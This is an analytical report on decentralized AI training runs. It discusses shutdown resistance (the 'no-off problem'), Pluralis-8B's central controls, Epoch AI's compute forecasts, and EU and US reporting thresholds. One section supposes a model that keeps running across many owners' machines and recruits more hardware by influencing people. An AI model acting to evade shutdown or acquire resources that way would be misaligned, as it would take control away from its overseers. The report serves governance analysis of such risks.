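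Splitting a model also changes what it takes to delete it. With an ordinary model, an overseer has to find every copy of the file, since one missed copy is enough to restore it. A split model stops working when every copy of any one stage is gone. The transforms make recovery harder, because an old backup of the missing stage would not fit the current versions of the others. The network would have to restore all the stages from backups saved at the same moment. It would need such backups to survive failures, but anyone who could collect them all would have the whole model.

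### The no-off problem

A few people can cut the power to a data center. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers a model that runs on machines belonging to many owners. It keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its layers, so stopping it would require the owners to withdraw at about the same time. They may not want to, because a useful model earns them money, and newcomers would also have to turn down that income for the shutdown to work. Long also imagines a model that could recruit more machines for itself by influencing people, either because training went wrong or because someone designed it that way.

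Long describes one emergency measure that could work during training, in which outsiders spend heavily to join the run again and again and send bad gradients until the model is ruined. This would work only while the network checks contributions imperfectly. If checking becomes nearly perfect and takes few resources, the only option left may be to disrupt communications physically. Better protection against the saboteurs and backdoors described in the previous section would therefore make it harder for outsiders to stop a dangerous run.

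Kryś and colleagues share the concern. They point out that governments keep some control even over a model with published weights, because serving it to many users takes specialized chips that are usually in large data centers. But a true peer-to-peer network might be able to train or run a model "with no obvious point of accountability or intervention," and they know of no clear solution.

To stop the run, an overseer would need only the participants holding one particular stage to leave, not all participants, so Long overstates this part of the problem. Pluralis-8B typically had about 15 workers in each middle stage, and the whole pipeline moved at the pace of its slowest stage. Around step 38,000, throughput dropped because one middle stage had lost much of its computing power. Still, removing a stage completely would require reaching all its workers, many of whom could be in other countries,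 before the network could copy the stage to new workers.

### What Pluralis could halt

Pluralis-8B did not have a no-off problem. Pluralis ran several parts that the training could not do without:

| What Pluralis ran | What switching it off would have done |
|---|---|
| The trainers | Stopped training at once, because no text would enter the model |
| All 24 machines in the first and last stages | Stopped training at once, because no passage could complete its route |
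| The Authorizer, which admits machines | Kept newcomers out immediately and shut out current contributors as their credentials expired |
| Four machines in each middle stage, which did all the averaging | Let the contributors' copies drift apart |
| The storage for checkpoints | Left new contributors with no weights to start from |

(The public dashboard that Pluralis runs labels the trainers as all its own.)

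The Authorizer is a single service. Before admitting a machine, it can check the machine's hardware and connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it is running an unmodified copy of the software. The Authorizer then assigns the machine to a stage and issues a signed credential. Machines check each other's credentials directly, so the Authorizer plays no part in the training. The credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can remove a contributor by not renewing them.

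According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, contributors must also identify themselves with a Hugging Face account. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they say they don't know personally. But Pluralis had account names and internet addresses, which would help an investigator much more than the list of cryptographic keys on Psyche.

The contributors had far less power over the run. When many of them left at the same time around step 40,000, the training error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Even if all of them had left, Pluralis could have continued more slowly on its own machines, as it had done at the start.

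The contributors also could not have continued the run without Pluralis. The software is public, so they could have removed the credential check, but they would have had to train replacements for 12 of the 32 layers. In this respect, splitting the model made the run easier to stop permanently than INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, whose contributors all had full copies. Pluralis also decided when to end the run. It had set the learning-rate schedule for 154,900 steps, enough to go through all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but stopped after 60,000.

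### Could Pluralis assemble the weights?

Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights." This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages, and those machines saved each stage to cloud storage every 500 steps. Pluralis could have assembled the whole model from one saved copy of each stage. It probably intended to do this with its previous run, Node0. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the team wanted to move saved checkpoints into conventional software for fine-tuning and evaluation.

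An overseer with legal power over Pluralis could therefore have asked it to stop the run, hand over the weights for testing or delete them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes," and say they hope eventually to do without central coordination.

Pluralis's next run made the system less centralized in one way and more centralized in another. In September 2026, the company tested a new version of Agora by training Pluralis-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 62.4 billion tokens, which took about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula. In the new version, workers pass their results directly to each other, so separate trainers are no longer needed to carry them. But workers now find each other and record their progress through a new central register, the Metadata Store, which runs on Pluralis's own infrastructure, according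 to its *Training Architecture*.

In Pluralis-8B, the participating machines had kept that register jointly. Avraham and colleagues found that lookups took nine to ten times as long after contributors joined, because requests had to pass through slow machines. A central register avoids this delay. Engineers who want a fast, reliable system therefore have a practical reason to keep some central control, even when they aim to eliminate it.

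Pluralis is explicitly trying to make training hard to interrupt. Its *Overview* of the system describes a government canceling cloud contracts at short notice, and states that training should then slow down instead of stopping. Pluralis-8B's training would have stopped if the order had covered Pluralis's own contracts, because the first and last stages ran on rented cloud machines. To prevent that, Pluralis would have to let contributors hold every stage and do the averaging, and give them a way to admit newcomers and store backups without the company. Each change would remove one of the controls in the table.

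### The case that decentralization reduces risk

Although Long calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of this approach, he argues that decentralized training would be safer overall than training by a few large companies.

Long argues that if students everywhere learn from AI tutors built on a handful of models, a few companies could shape how a generation sees the world. He also argues that competition between those companies pushes them to release models before they are safe. He expects cooperation to reduce that pressure, because a network that pays its contributors could assemble more computing power than any company. His evidence is Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022. That is roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw at full power.

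Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will run if someone pays them, but mining machines can't train language models. Kryś and colleagues add that they expect large companies to stay ahead, because those companies can quickly adopt any training method that proves useful. In that case the race would continue, with the networks as additional competitors.

Long's second argument is that a decentralized run's data, design and algorithms are public, which removes the whole risk of secretly poisoned models. Pluralis-8B supports part of this argument. Its dataset and software were public, and the trainers supplied the text, so contributors couldn't choose what to train on, whereas those in the Covenant-72B run could.

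But a public recipe doesn't show that everyone followed it. A contributor who got modified software past the Authorizer could have sent altered weights to be averaged. Snewin describes the check on Node0's software as weak, and Pluralis's overview lists defenses against hostile participants as future work. Unextractable weights would make the problem worse, since outsiders couldn't examine the trained model.

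Long also expects shared governance to prevent misuse, because many participants would have to agree before anyone could change the model. Pluralis-8B didn't test this. Contributors received a score and a place in a public ranking, but Avraham and colleagues describe no votes or ownership shares, and Pluralis made the main decisions. Shared governance could still fail to prevent misuse if most participants profit from a use that harms other people.

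The last part of the case is wider access. Long argues that smaller countries could own part of a leading model and help decide how it works without paying for a whole data center. Pluralis-8B did let people take part with a single graphics card, but two-thirds of the addresses that asked to join never got in, and the limit on network delay favored machines near Pluralis's own. For one run, the joining guide told contributors to use machines in North America.

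Kryś and colleagues see access to private data as another possible benefit. Hospitals or companies that won't send their records to an AI developer might help train a model if the records never left their own computers. Pluralis-8B used only public text, so it provides no evidence on this.

Both the benefits Long hopes for and the no-off problem depend on taking control away from any single company. A network could try to keep a shared off switch. For example, seven independent organizations could jointly control the Authorizer, with at least four needed to renew the contributors' credentials. No single organization could then take over the run, and any four could end it by refusing to renew credentials. This would work only as long as participants kept using software that checks the credentials and didn't hold enough of the model to continue without the Authorizer.

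## Epoch AI's forecast: how large such runs could become

Every decentralized run described so far was small by the standards of the leading AI companies, so how much the no-off problem matters depends partly on how large such runs can become. In the most detailed forecast, published in December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs, the largest ones by the leading companies, had recently grown about fivefold a year, but they still used about 1,000 times as much compute.

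### Extending the trend

If decentralized runs grow 20 times a year and frontier runs grow 5 times, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(4) = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, around mid-2031. That estimate fits a gap of about 2,000-fold, so the 1,000-fold figure is probably rounded. The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. The table assumes that the frontier grows 5-fold a year and that the gap starts at 1,000-fold.

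| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Yearly shrinkage of the gap | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 6 times | 3.9 |
| 20 times | 4 times | 5.0 |
| 14 times | 2.8 times | 6.7 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 10 |
| 7 times | 1.4 times | 21 |
| 5 times | none | never |

The third row is included because a 600,000-fold increase over five full years works out to 14-fold growth a year. A difference of a few months in the starting date can therefore move the crossing date by more than a year.

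The opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) cites Epoch AI's growth rates and concludes that the gap will close and only the timing is uncertain. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Slow connections or a shortage of computers could end it.

### Are the connections fast enough?

Epoch AI is optimistic about bandwidth and bases its argument on INTELLECT-1, which sent 8-bit numbers after every 100 local steps. Using 4-bit numbers would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of them would cut it by another factor of four. The same connections could then handle a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so a model eight times as large would take 64 times the compute. Continuing to train while the data travels would allow the model to double in size again, which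 would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would allow a run with 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That total is too high by Epoch AI's own method. A larger model needs a larger cluster to finish on time, and a larger cluster finishes its local steps sooner, which leaves less time for the exchange to run in the background. INTELLECT-1's nodes worked for 38 minutes and then exchanged for about 7. For a model *n* times as large, Epoch AI estimates that the local work would take 38 ÷ n^0.7 minutes, but it applies this correction only to the last step of its argument. If the correction applies throughout, the compressed exchange takes 7n ÷ 8 minutes, which equals the local work time when *n* is about 9. That allows about 85 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of a frontier run at the end of 2025.

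Stronger compression could narrow the gap further. Covenant-72B's nodes sent only about 0.2 bits per weight, compared with 8 for INTELLECT-1, and still produced a decent model. The loss in quality also looks tolerable. On Epoch AI's general capability scale, INTELLECT-1 scores about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI warns that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and it expects some to fail.

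Epoch AI also thinks developers can manage unreliable machines and untrusted contributors. Macrocosmos's experience suggests this takes time. In June 2025 it opened its training system, IOTA, to anyone who wanted to help train a 15-billion-parameter model. The system collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Macrocosmos went back to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and spent most of the next year running more than 700 experiments on it.

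### Finding enough computers

In principle, the world has plenty of hardware for such runs. Epoch AI counts AI chips with the combined computing power of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centers have the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total, and many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods. Epoch AI estimates how much of this computing power a network could realistically attract by looking at two networks that have already pooled many people's machines.

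Folding@home borrows volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps in the search for new drugs. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this comes to:

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is similar to the compute used for GPT-4 or Llama 3. But the calculation assumes that volunteers would keep up their peak effort for more than three months, and that their machines could train a model as efficiently as they simulate proteins.

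Bitcoin pays the people who supply its machines. These miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and together they make about 943 × 10^18 guesses per second. Equipment for each 10^18 guesses per second costs about $30 million, so the network's equipment is worth roughly $30 billion. The same money could build an AI data center that draws about one gigawatt and can train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

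Long drew a bolder conclusion from Bitcoin because he compared electricity use instead of investment. If miners use the machines Epoch AI assumes, Bitcoin mining draws about 14 gigawatts, as much as 14 of those data centers. But AI hardware costs far more per watt, so the money invested in Bitcoin would pay for only one such data center. Investment is the better measure because a training network would need different hardware from what miners use.

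Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer training as well, runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they do now. Epoch AI says that growth could therefore continue at its current rate for three to six years, but that appears to be a mistake. At the runs' current growth rate of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The published range instead fits a rate of 4 times a year, which is how fast the gap closes.

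The forecast's starting point seems to contain another error. Epoch AI credits Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. Based on the number and length of its rounds, the Covenant-72B run averaged only about 6 × 10^16, which makes the data center about 5,000 times faster. Epoch AI's range of 30 to 3,000 also makes sense only if the largest networks run at around 10^17.

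Both corrections strengthen Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralized runs are technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach it this decade. If the growth trends for decentralized and frontier runs continued until they met, each would use about 2 × 10^30 FLOP per run, more than 600 times what hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's could provide. The companies that can afford such runs have little reason to train over the internet, because they can build more efficient data centers. That leaves smaller companies, which have to persuade other people to contribute machines.

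### What this means for regulation

Decentralized runs could limit what regulation can reach even if they don't catch up with centralized ones. If a government enforces a rule by monitoring large data centers, a developer could avoid it by training on a network of scattered machines, as long as the network can handle a model of the size the rule covers. Epoch AI concludes that the largest feasible decentralized run sets a lower limit on the size of models that this kind of enforcement can cover. A network the size of Folding@home would put that limit at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a scale that only GPT-4 and its rivals had reached a few years ago.

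The limit depends on how the government enforces the rule. For Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, a regulator could have gone to the company in charge. Epoch AI's point applies mainly to runs that have no such company or whose organizers are hiding or beyond the regulator's reach.

### How the forecast held up in 2026

A year later, the largest completed run whose compute is known is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It was already under way when Epoch AI published its forecast, and it falls within the forecast's range for the largest runs at that time. If the record had grown 20-fold in a year, it would now be about 10^25 FLOP.

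The slowdown is also visible over a longer period. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which had finished about 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth per year, no faster than the frontier. In Epoch AI's comparison, the largest frontier runs used roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2025. If their compute has kept growing fivefold per year, they now use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the gap between them and the largest decentralized runs has widened from 1,000-fold to about 6,000-fold.

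One slow year doesn't show that the trend has ended, since a single well-funded project could put the record back on it. Teutonic-I, the winner of this summer's contest on Bittensor, may also have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Dendrite Holdings gives no total, but it reports 2,163 duels on its page. If each challenger trained on an average of 4.3 billion tokens, the contest as a whole used as much compute as Covenant-72B. Much of that compute would have gone into losing models, so the total would overstate the amount used to train the winner.

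### Why parameter counts mislead

Several announcements in 2026 made progress seem much faster because they compared only parameter counts. But a developer can train a huge model for a few steps at very little cost.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107 billion | 4,000 steps | probably under 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10^20 |
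| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^22 |

The model at the top belongs to the blockchain company 0G Labs. Two weeks after the announcement of Covenant-72B, 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a model 48% larger eight months earlier, over ordinary internet connections. The underlying paper, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), describes a more modest experiment, which used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers and software that slowed the links between them to imitate a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The training data was WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

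The experiment was a useful test of the method. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for ordinary data parallelism on the same slow links, but its final loss was 4.20 instead of 3.90. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it raises perplexity from about 49 to about 67, and both figures are poor for a model of this size. Even a full month at that speed would have covered fewer than 10 billion tokens and used about an eightieth of Covenant-72B's compute. In its blog post *DiLoCoX*, 0G acknowledges that the run was a proof of concept on a simulated slow network.

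In the press release, 0G Labs also announced that it had begun retraining the model in public and would release all the weights and checkpoints. The weights were not yet available when the blog post was written, and there is no sign that the company has released them since. On December 3, 2026, it unveiled a model called 0GM-2.0. The selling point this time is memory, according to *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026).

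Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B over the internet on 48 rented chips in five American data centers, stopping after about two days to save money. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side, which supports Epoch AI's view that slow connections are not the main obstacle. But at 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed more than five years to give the model as much text per parameter as Covenant-72B received. Victor reported a larger model in May 2026, when Jon Durbin of the Bittensor project Chutes demonstrated training with 176 billion parameters on four nodes, but the parameter count does not show how much training took place.

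The same confusion appeared in a description of the trillion-parameter run planned on Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz described the plan as 14 times the scale of Covenant-72B, to be completed in roughly four weeks. But a model 14 times as large, trained on the same amount of text per parameter, needs about 190 times as much compute, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. At the average speed of the Covenant-72B run, that would take nearly 50 years.

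No trillion-parameter run has followed yet. TAO Daily reported that Steeves planned to work up from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion, 100 billion and then a trillion. By August 2026 the subnet had finished the 10-billion stage, with Teutonic-I, and published untrained weights for the 100-billion stage. That larger model is about 50% bigger than Covenant-72B, but each token uses only eight of the 256 "experts" in a layer, plus one that all tokens share, according to greyAll's copy of the project page. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens would therefore take only a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

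### What home computers manage now

CrowdGPT, a new project for training models on ordinary people's computers, shows how far home training still has to go. Its first model has about 657 million parameters. According to CrowdGPT's download page, *Crowd-v1*, the weights were still random as of December 2026, and the model can't produce coherent text until participants have trained it.

A model this size is small enough for a home connection. At 60 megabits per second, uploading and downloading a 16-bit number for every weight would take about six minutes. But training such a small model takes very little compute. With as much text per parameter as Covenant-72B, it would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which INTELLECT-1's network could have supplied in 40 minutes.

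Gaming cards can do more when a company organizes the work, as Pluralis-8B showed. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that Chutes also announced a run in September 2026, with an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 cards, and said it had cost $6,500. A hobby group could afford that, but a run on that budget is small.

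### Does a lagging run matter for safety?

Frontier compute grows so fast that a 1,000-fold gap amounts to a little over four years. Later models also get more out of the same compute, because developers keep finding better designs and training methods. Epoch AI expects such improvements, together with better chips, to keep decentralized models from falling very far behind.

How soon this could become dangerous depends on how quickly training gets more efficient. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports the Chinese company's claim that the design of its Kimi K3 model delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. If developers found and published an improvement of that size every year, a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could match the frontier models of late 2025 in under four years, and a run the size of Covenant-72B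 could do so in about eight. If those frontier models could already help someone do serious harm, models that matched them would be dangerous even though the newest models would be far ahead by then.

For now, the marginal risk is small, since much better models are free to download. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and the model scored close to the leading American models on popular tests, although its hacking skills were far behind theirs in a British test. The risk would grow if companies stopped publishing such models, whether for profit or because of new laws. A decentralized run could then produce the strongest model that anyone can download, even if it were years behind the frontier. Alibaba has kept its last three models closed, according to Fair Observer's article.

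A network can also improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The reinforcement learning on Reliquary more than doubled a model's score at fixing software bugs with only about 10^21 FLOP. Folding@home at its peak performed that many operations in about seven minutes, so a shortage of computers would hardly limit such training.

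## The EU AI Act and US state laws: who must report a shared run

Laws on advanced AI usually impose duties on a model's developer once the model's training compute passes a threshold. Decentralized runs make both the threshold and the duties harder to apply, because many owners share the computing and it may be unclear who the developer is. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on both questions, and two of the runs described so far have already passed the lower of its two compute thresholds.

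### Two marks in EU law

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act's definition includes no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. The Commission, which enforces these rules, will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took more compute than that, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less.

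The company or person responsible for a general-purpose model, called the provider, has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

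The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP of total training compute. The law presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and classes it as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. This can happen before training begins, because developers of large models plan their computing in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep checking during training. For a permissionless run, the later checks would matter more than the first estimate. Covenant AI didn't know how many participants would join its run, and it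 had to change its training schedule when fewer joined than it expected.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed many of the Act's requirements but left the 10^25 threshold and the duties of model providers in place.

The table compares four runs with both EU marks and with the threshold in California's law, which is discussed below.

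| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | Share of 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | Share of 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10^22 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | 290% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 480% | 4.8% | 0.48% |

All four would have passed the lower threshold under the Commission's first proposal. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the threshold rose from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23 in the final version. The Commission explains that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research nonprofits, and that it did not consider these typical of the models the Act should cover.

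When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Decentralized runs are still far from the higher threshold. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak, which Epoch AI considers a realistic possibility, could train a model with about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only a fifth of California's 10^26.

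### Which computing counts

The European Commission's guidelines leave little room for an organizer to argue that no part of a shared run is large enough to matter because each contributor does only a fraction of the work. If a developer makes a model by combining or averaging the weights of other models, the compute behind all of them counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Averaging pseudo-gradients, as the nodes did in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, is much like averaging weights, so under EU law a run has the same total compute whether it takes place in one building or on thirty owners' machines.

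The guidelines also exclude from the compute count any calculations that a system repeats to save memory, so the right figure for Pluralis-8B is probably closer to the formula's 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP than to the 3.08 × 10^22 that Pluralis measured.

The 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds count computing differently for runs like INTELLECT-2, in which outside machines generate practice answers. Only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights counts toward 10^23, which seems to exclude generating the answers, more than four-fifths of the work in INTELLECT-2. The provider must count the computing used to generate any non-public training text toward 10^25, including text it later discards, but can leave out text that anyone can download, such as the four million solutions in SYNTHETIC-2. A developer could therefore lower a model's total toward 10^25 by publishing the generated text, even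 though the model would learn just as much from it.

It is less clear how to count rejected work. Covenant AI's validator rejected nearly a third of the submissions. These never changed the weights, so they don't count toward the 10^23 threshold, but they might count toward the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission counts discarded text because the developer had to generate all of it to find the good part, and the same reasoning could apply to the losing entries in the Teutonic contest. The guidelines don't address rejected submissions or losing entries.

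Small errors are not a problem, since the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The two token counts for Covenant-72B differ by only about 12%.

Under a separate rule, people who improve someone else's model become the provider of the new version only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether they used more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. If they can't find or estimate that figure, and the original doesn't pose systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Reliquary run used about 10^21 FLOP, or 3% of that limit, so its organizers would probably have no duties under this test. But the run more than doubled the model's score at fixing software bugs, and the Commission could argue that this change was significant regardless of compute.

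### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. The provider can be anywhere in the world, as long as it makes the model available in the EU, for example by uploading the weights to a public repository. The provider is then the developer that uploaded the model, not the company that runs the repository.

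The European Commission's guidelines also cover joint projects. If several people or organizations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the provider is "usually" the consortium's coordinator. It can also be the consortium itself, and the Commission will decide case by case. The Commission gives no example in which every member is a provider.

This works well for runs with an organizer, which all the large ones have had, but it would work badly for the peer-to-peer network that worries Kryś and colleagues, because that network would have no coordinator. The words "other body" might be broad enough to cover such a network, but the AI Office would still need somebody to answer its questions.

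A model counts as on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A startup that gives away a model to promote its network would probably meet this condition. A group of hobbyists who trained a model for fun and put it online might not, and then the provider rules wouldn't apply to them. The guidelines give no example of such a group.

A developer that publishes checkpoints during a livestreamed run might become a provider under the EU AI Act before the run ends, once a public checkpoint is capable enough to count as general-purpose. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and counts its first upload to a public repository as placing it on the market.

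Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. At its average pace, Consilience would have passed 10^23 FLOP in early June 2025, after about 420 billion tokens. If a checkpoint from June or July was public, its provider probably has until 2027. That provider could be Nous Research, which organized the run, or the Psyche Foundation, whose account published the weights. Covenant-72B's training began in September 2025, so its provider gets no extra time.

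### What open release changes

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and publish its weights, its design and information on how to use it. A license doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The European Commission allows narrow restrictions on dangerous uses.

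The AI Act's open-source exemption never covers models with systemic risk. Every provider also still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, because published weights reveal little about the text used to train them.

Pluralis's approach would lose the exemption because it splits a model across a network so that nobody can obtain all the weights. The provider can't publish them, so it has to meet the full set of duties. Pluralis-8B is probably too small for this to matter, but a larger successor could face more paperwork than a model that anyone can download and alter.

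### Covenant-72B as a test case

Covenant-72B shows how far these rules apply to a large training run carried out by strangers. Some of the answers come directly from the Act or the guidelines, while others are inferences that no court or regulator has confirmed.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | Yes | Nearly settled: it generates text, handles varied tasks and used 4.8 times the indicative compute |
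| Does the law presume systemic risk? | No | Settled: it used less than 5% of the threshold |
| Who is the provider? | Covenant AI | Inference, from the definition and the example of a consortium |
| Are the contributors, the validators or Bittensor providers too? | Probably not | Inference |
| Does the open-source exemption apply? | Probably | Inference, from the license and the published weights |
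| Who has to document the training data? | The provider | Settled |
| Can the provider do so accurately? | Only in part | Inference, from how the run worked |
| Whom could the Commission fine? | The provider | Settled, but identifying Covenant AI as the provider is an inference |

There is a strong case that Covenant AI is the provider. It chose the text, wrote the software, set the schedule and published the model under its own name. In one example from the guidelines, a party that has another party develop a model for it and then places that model on the market is the provider. The contributors were in the position of the second party, because they did the computing but had no say in the release.

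Bittensor's status is less obvious because its network paid the contributors, but under the definition, paying for a model's development makes someone a provider only if they also place the model on the market under their own name. Covenant AI's break with Bittensor in April 2026 would make no difference, since the company had already released the model. Scoring contributions doesn't make a validator a provider either. Covenant AI probably ran the main validator itself, in which case the validator's status would hardly matter, because the same company released the model.

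Covenant AI also turned the finished model into a chatbot. Under the guidelines, a provider's own fine-tuning doesn't create a new model, so the same duties would continue.

Documenting the data would be harder. Covenant AI could easily describe the web pages it handed out and the mixture it used at the end of training. But contributors could have secretly trained on other text, including pirated books, so even an honest summary might not match what the model learned from. The company could require contributors to declare any other data, but it would have trouble enforcing this against people it knew only by an ID.

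Teutonic would have a much bigger problem, because its contestants choose their data privately and the organizers couldn't write a reliable summary of that data. The European Commission makes allowances for missing information about training data, but only for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### Fines and other powers

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could bankrupt a startup. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. If a contributor had secretly trained on undeclared text, Covenant AI could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The Commission might reply that letting anonymous people do the training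 was careless.

Contributors who are not providers can't be fined under this article. They may still be liable under other laws, such as copyright law, which the guidelines don't cover.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office says it prefers to discuss problems with the provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers.

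None of the powers on this list expressly allows the AI Office to stop training. It might be able to do so by requiring a provider to reduce a risk, but it is uncertain whether the law allows that. A recall would also have little effect on an open model, because the provider can take down its own page but can't retrieve other people's copies.

A provider outside the EU that qualifies for the open-source exemption also doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody there to contact. If a decentralized run's organizers live elsewhere, the office could find it much harder to enforce a fine than to establish its right to impose one.

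The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they show organizers how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

### California and New York

The two main US state laws set their thresholds much higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a detailed safety framework. SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a training run in advance, whereas the EU does for runs above its higher threshold.

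New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations, so it is still a theoretical question in both states whether people who train a model together could count as one developer. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, which would have fit a shared run. Under SB 53, the most obvious developer is the organizer, because starting the training is enough to count as a developer.

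The revenue test could matter more than the definition of a developer. A small startup might one day attract enough outside machines to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The owners of those machines would probably not be its affiliates, since affiliation normally requires one company to control the other or a third to control both. Their revenue would then not count toward the startup's, and it would avoid the heaviest duties even if its model was as capable as those of the largest companies.

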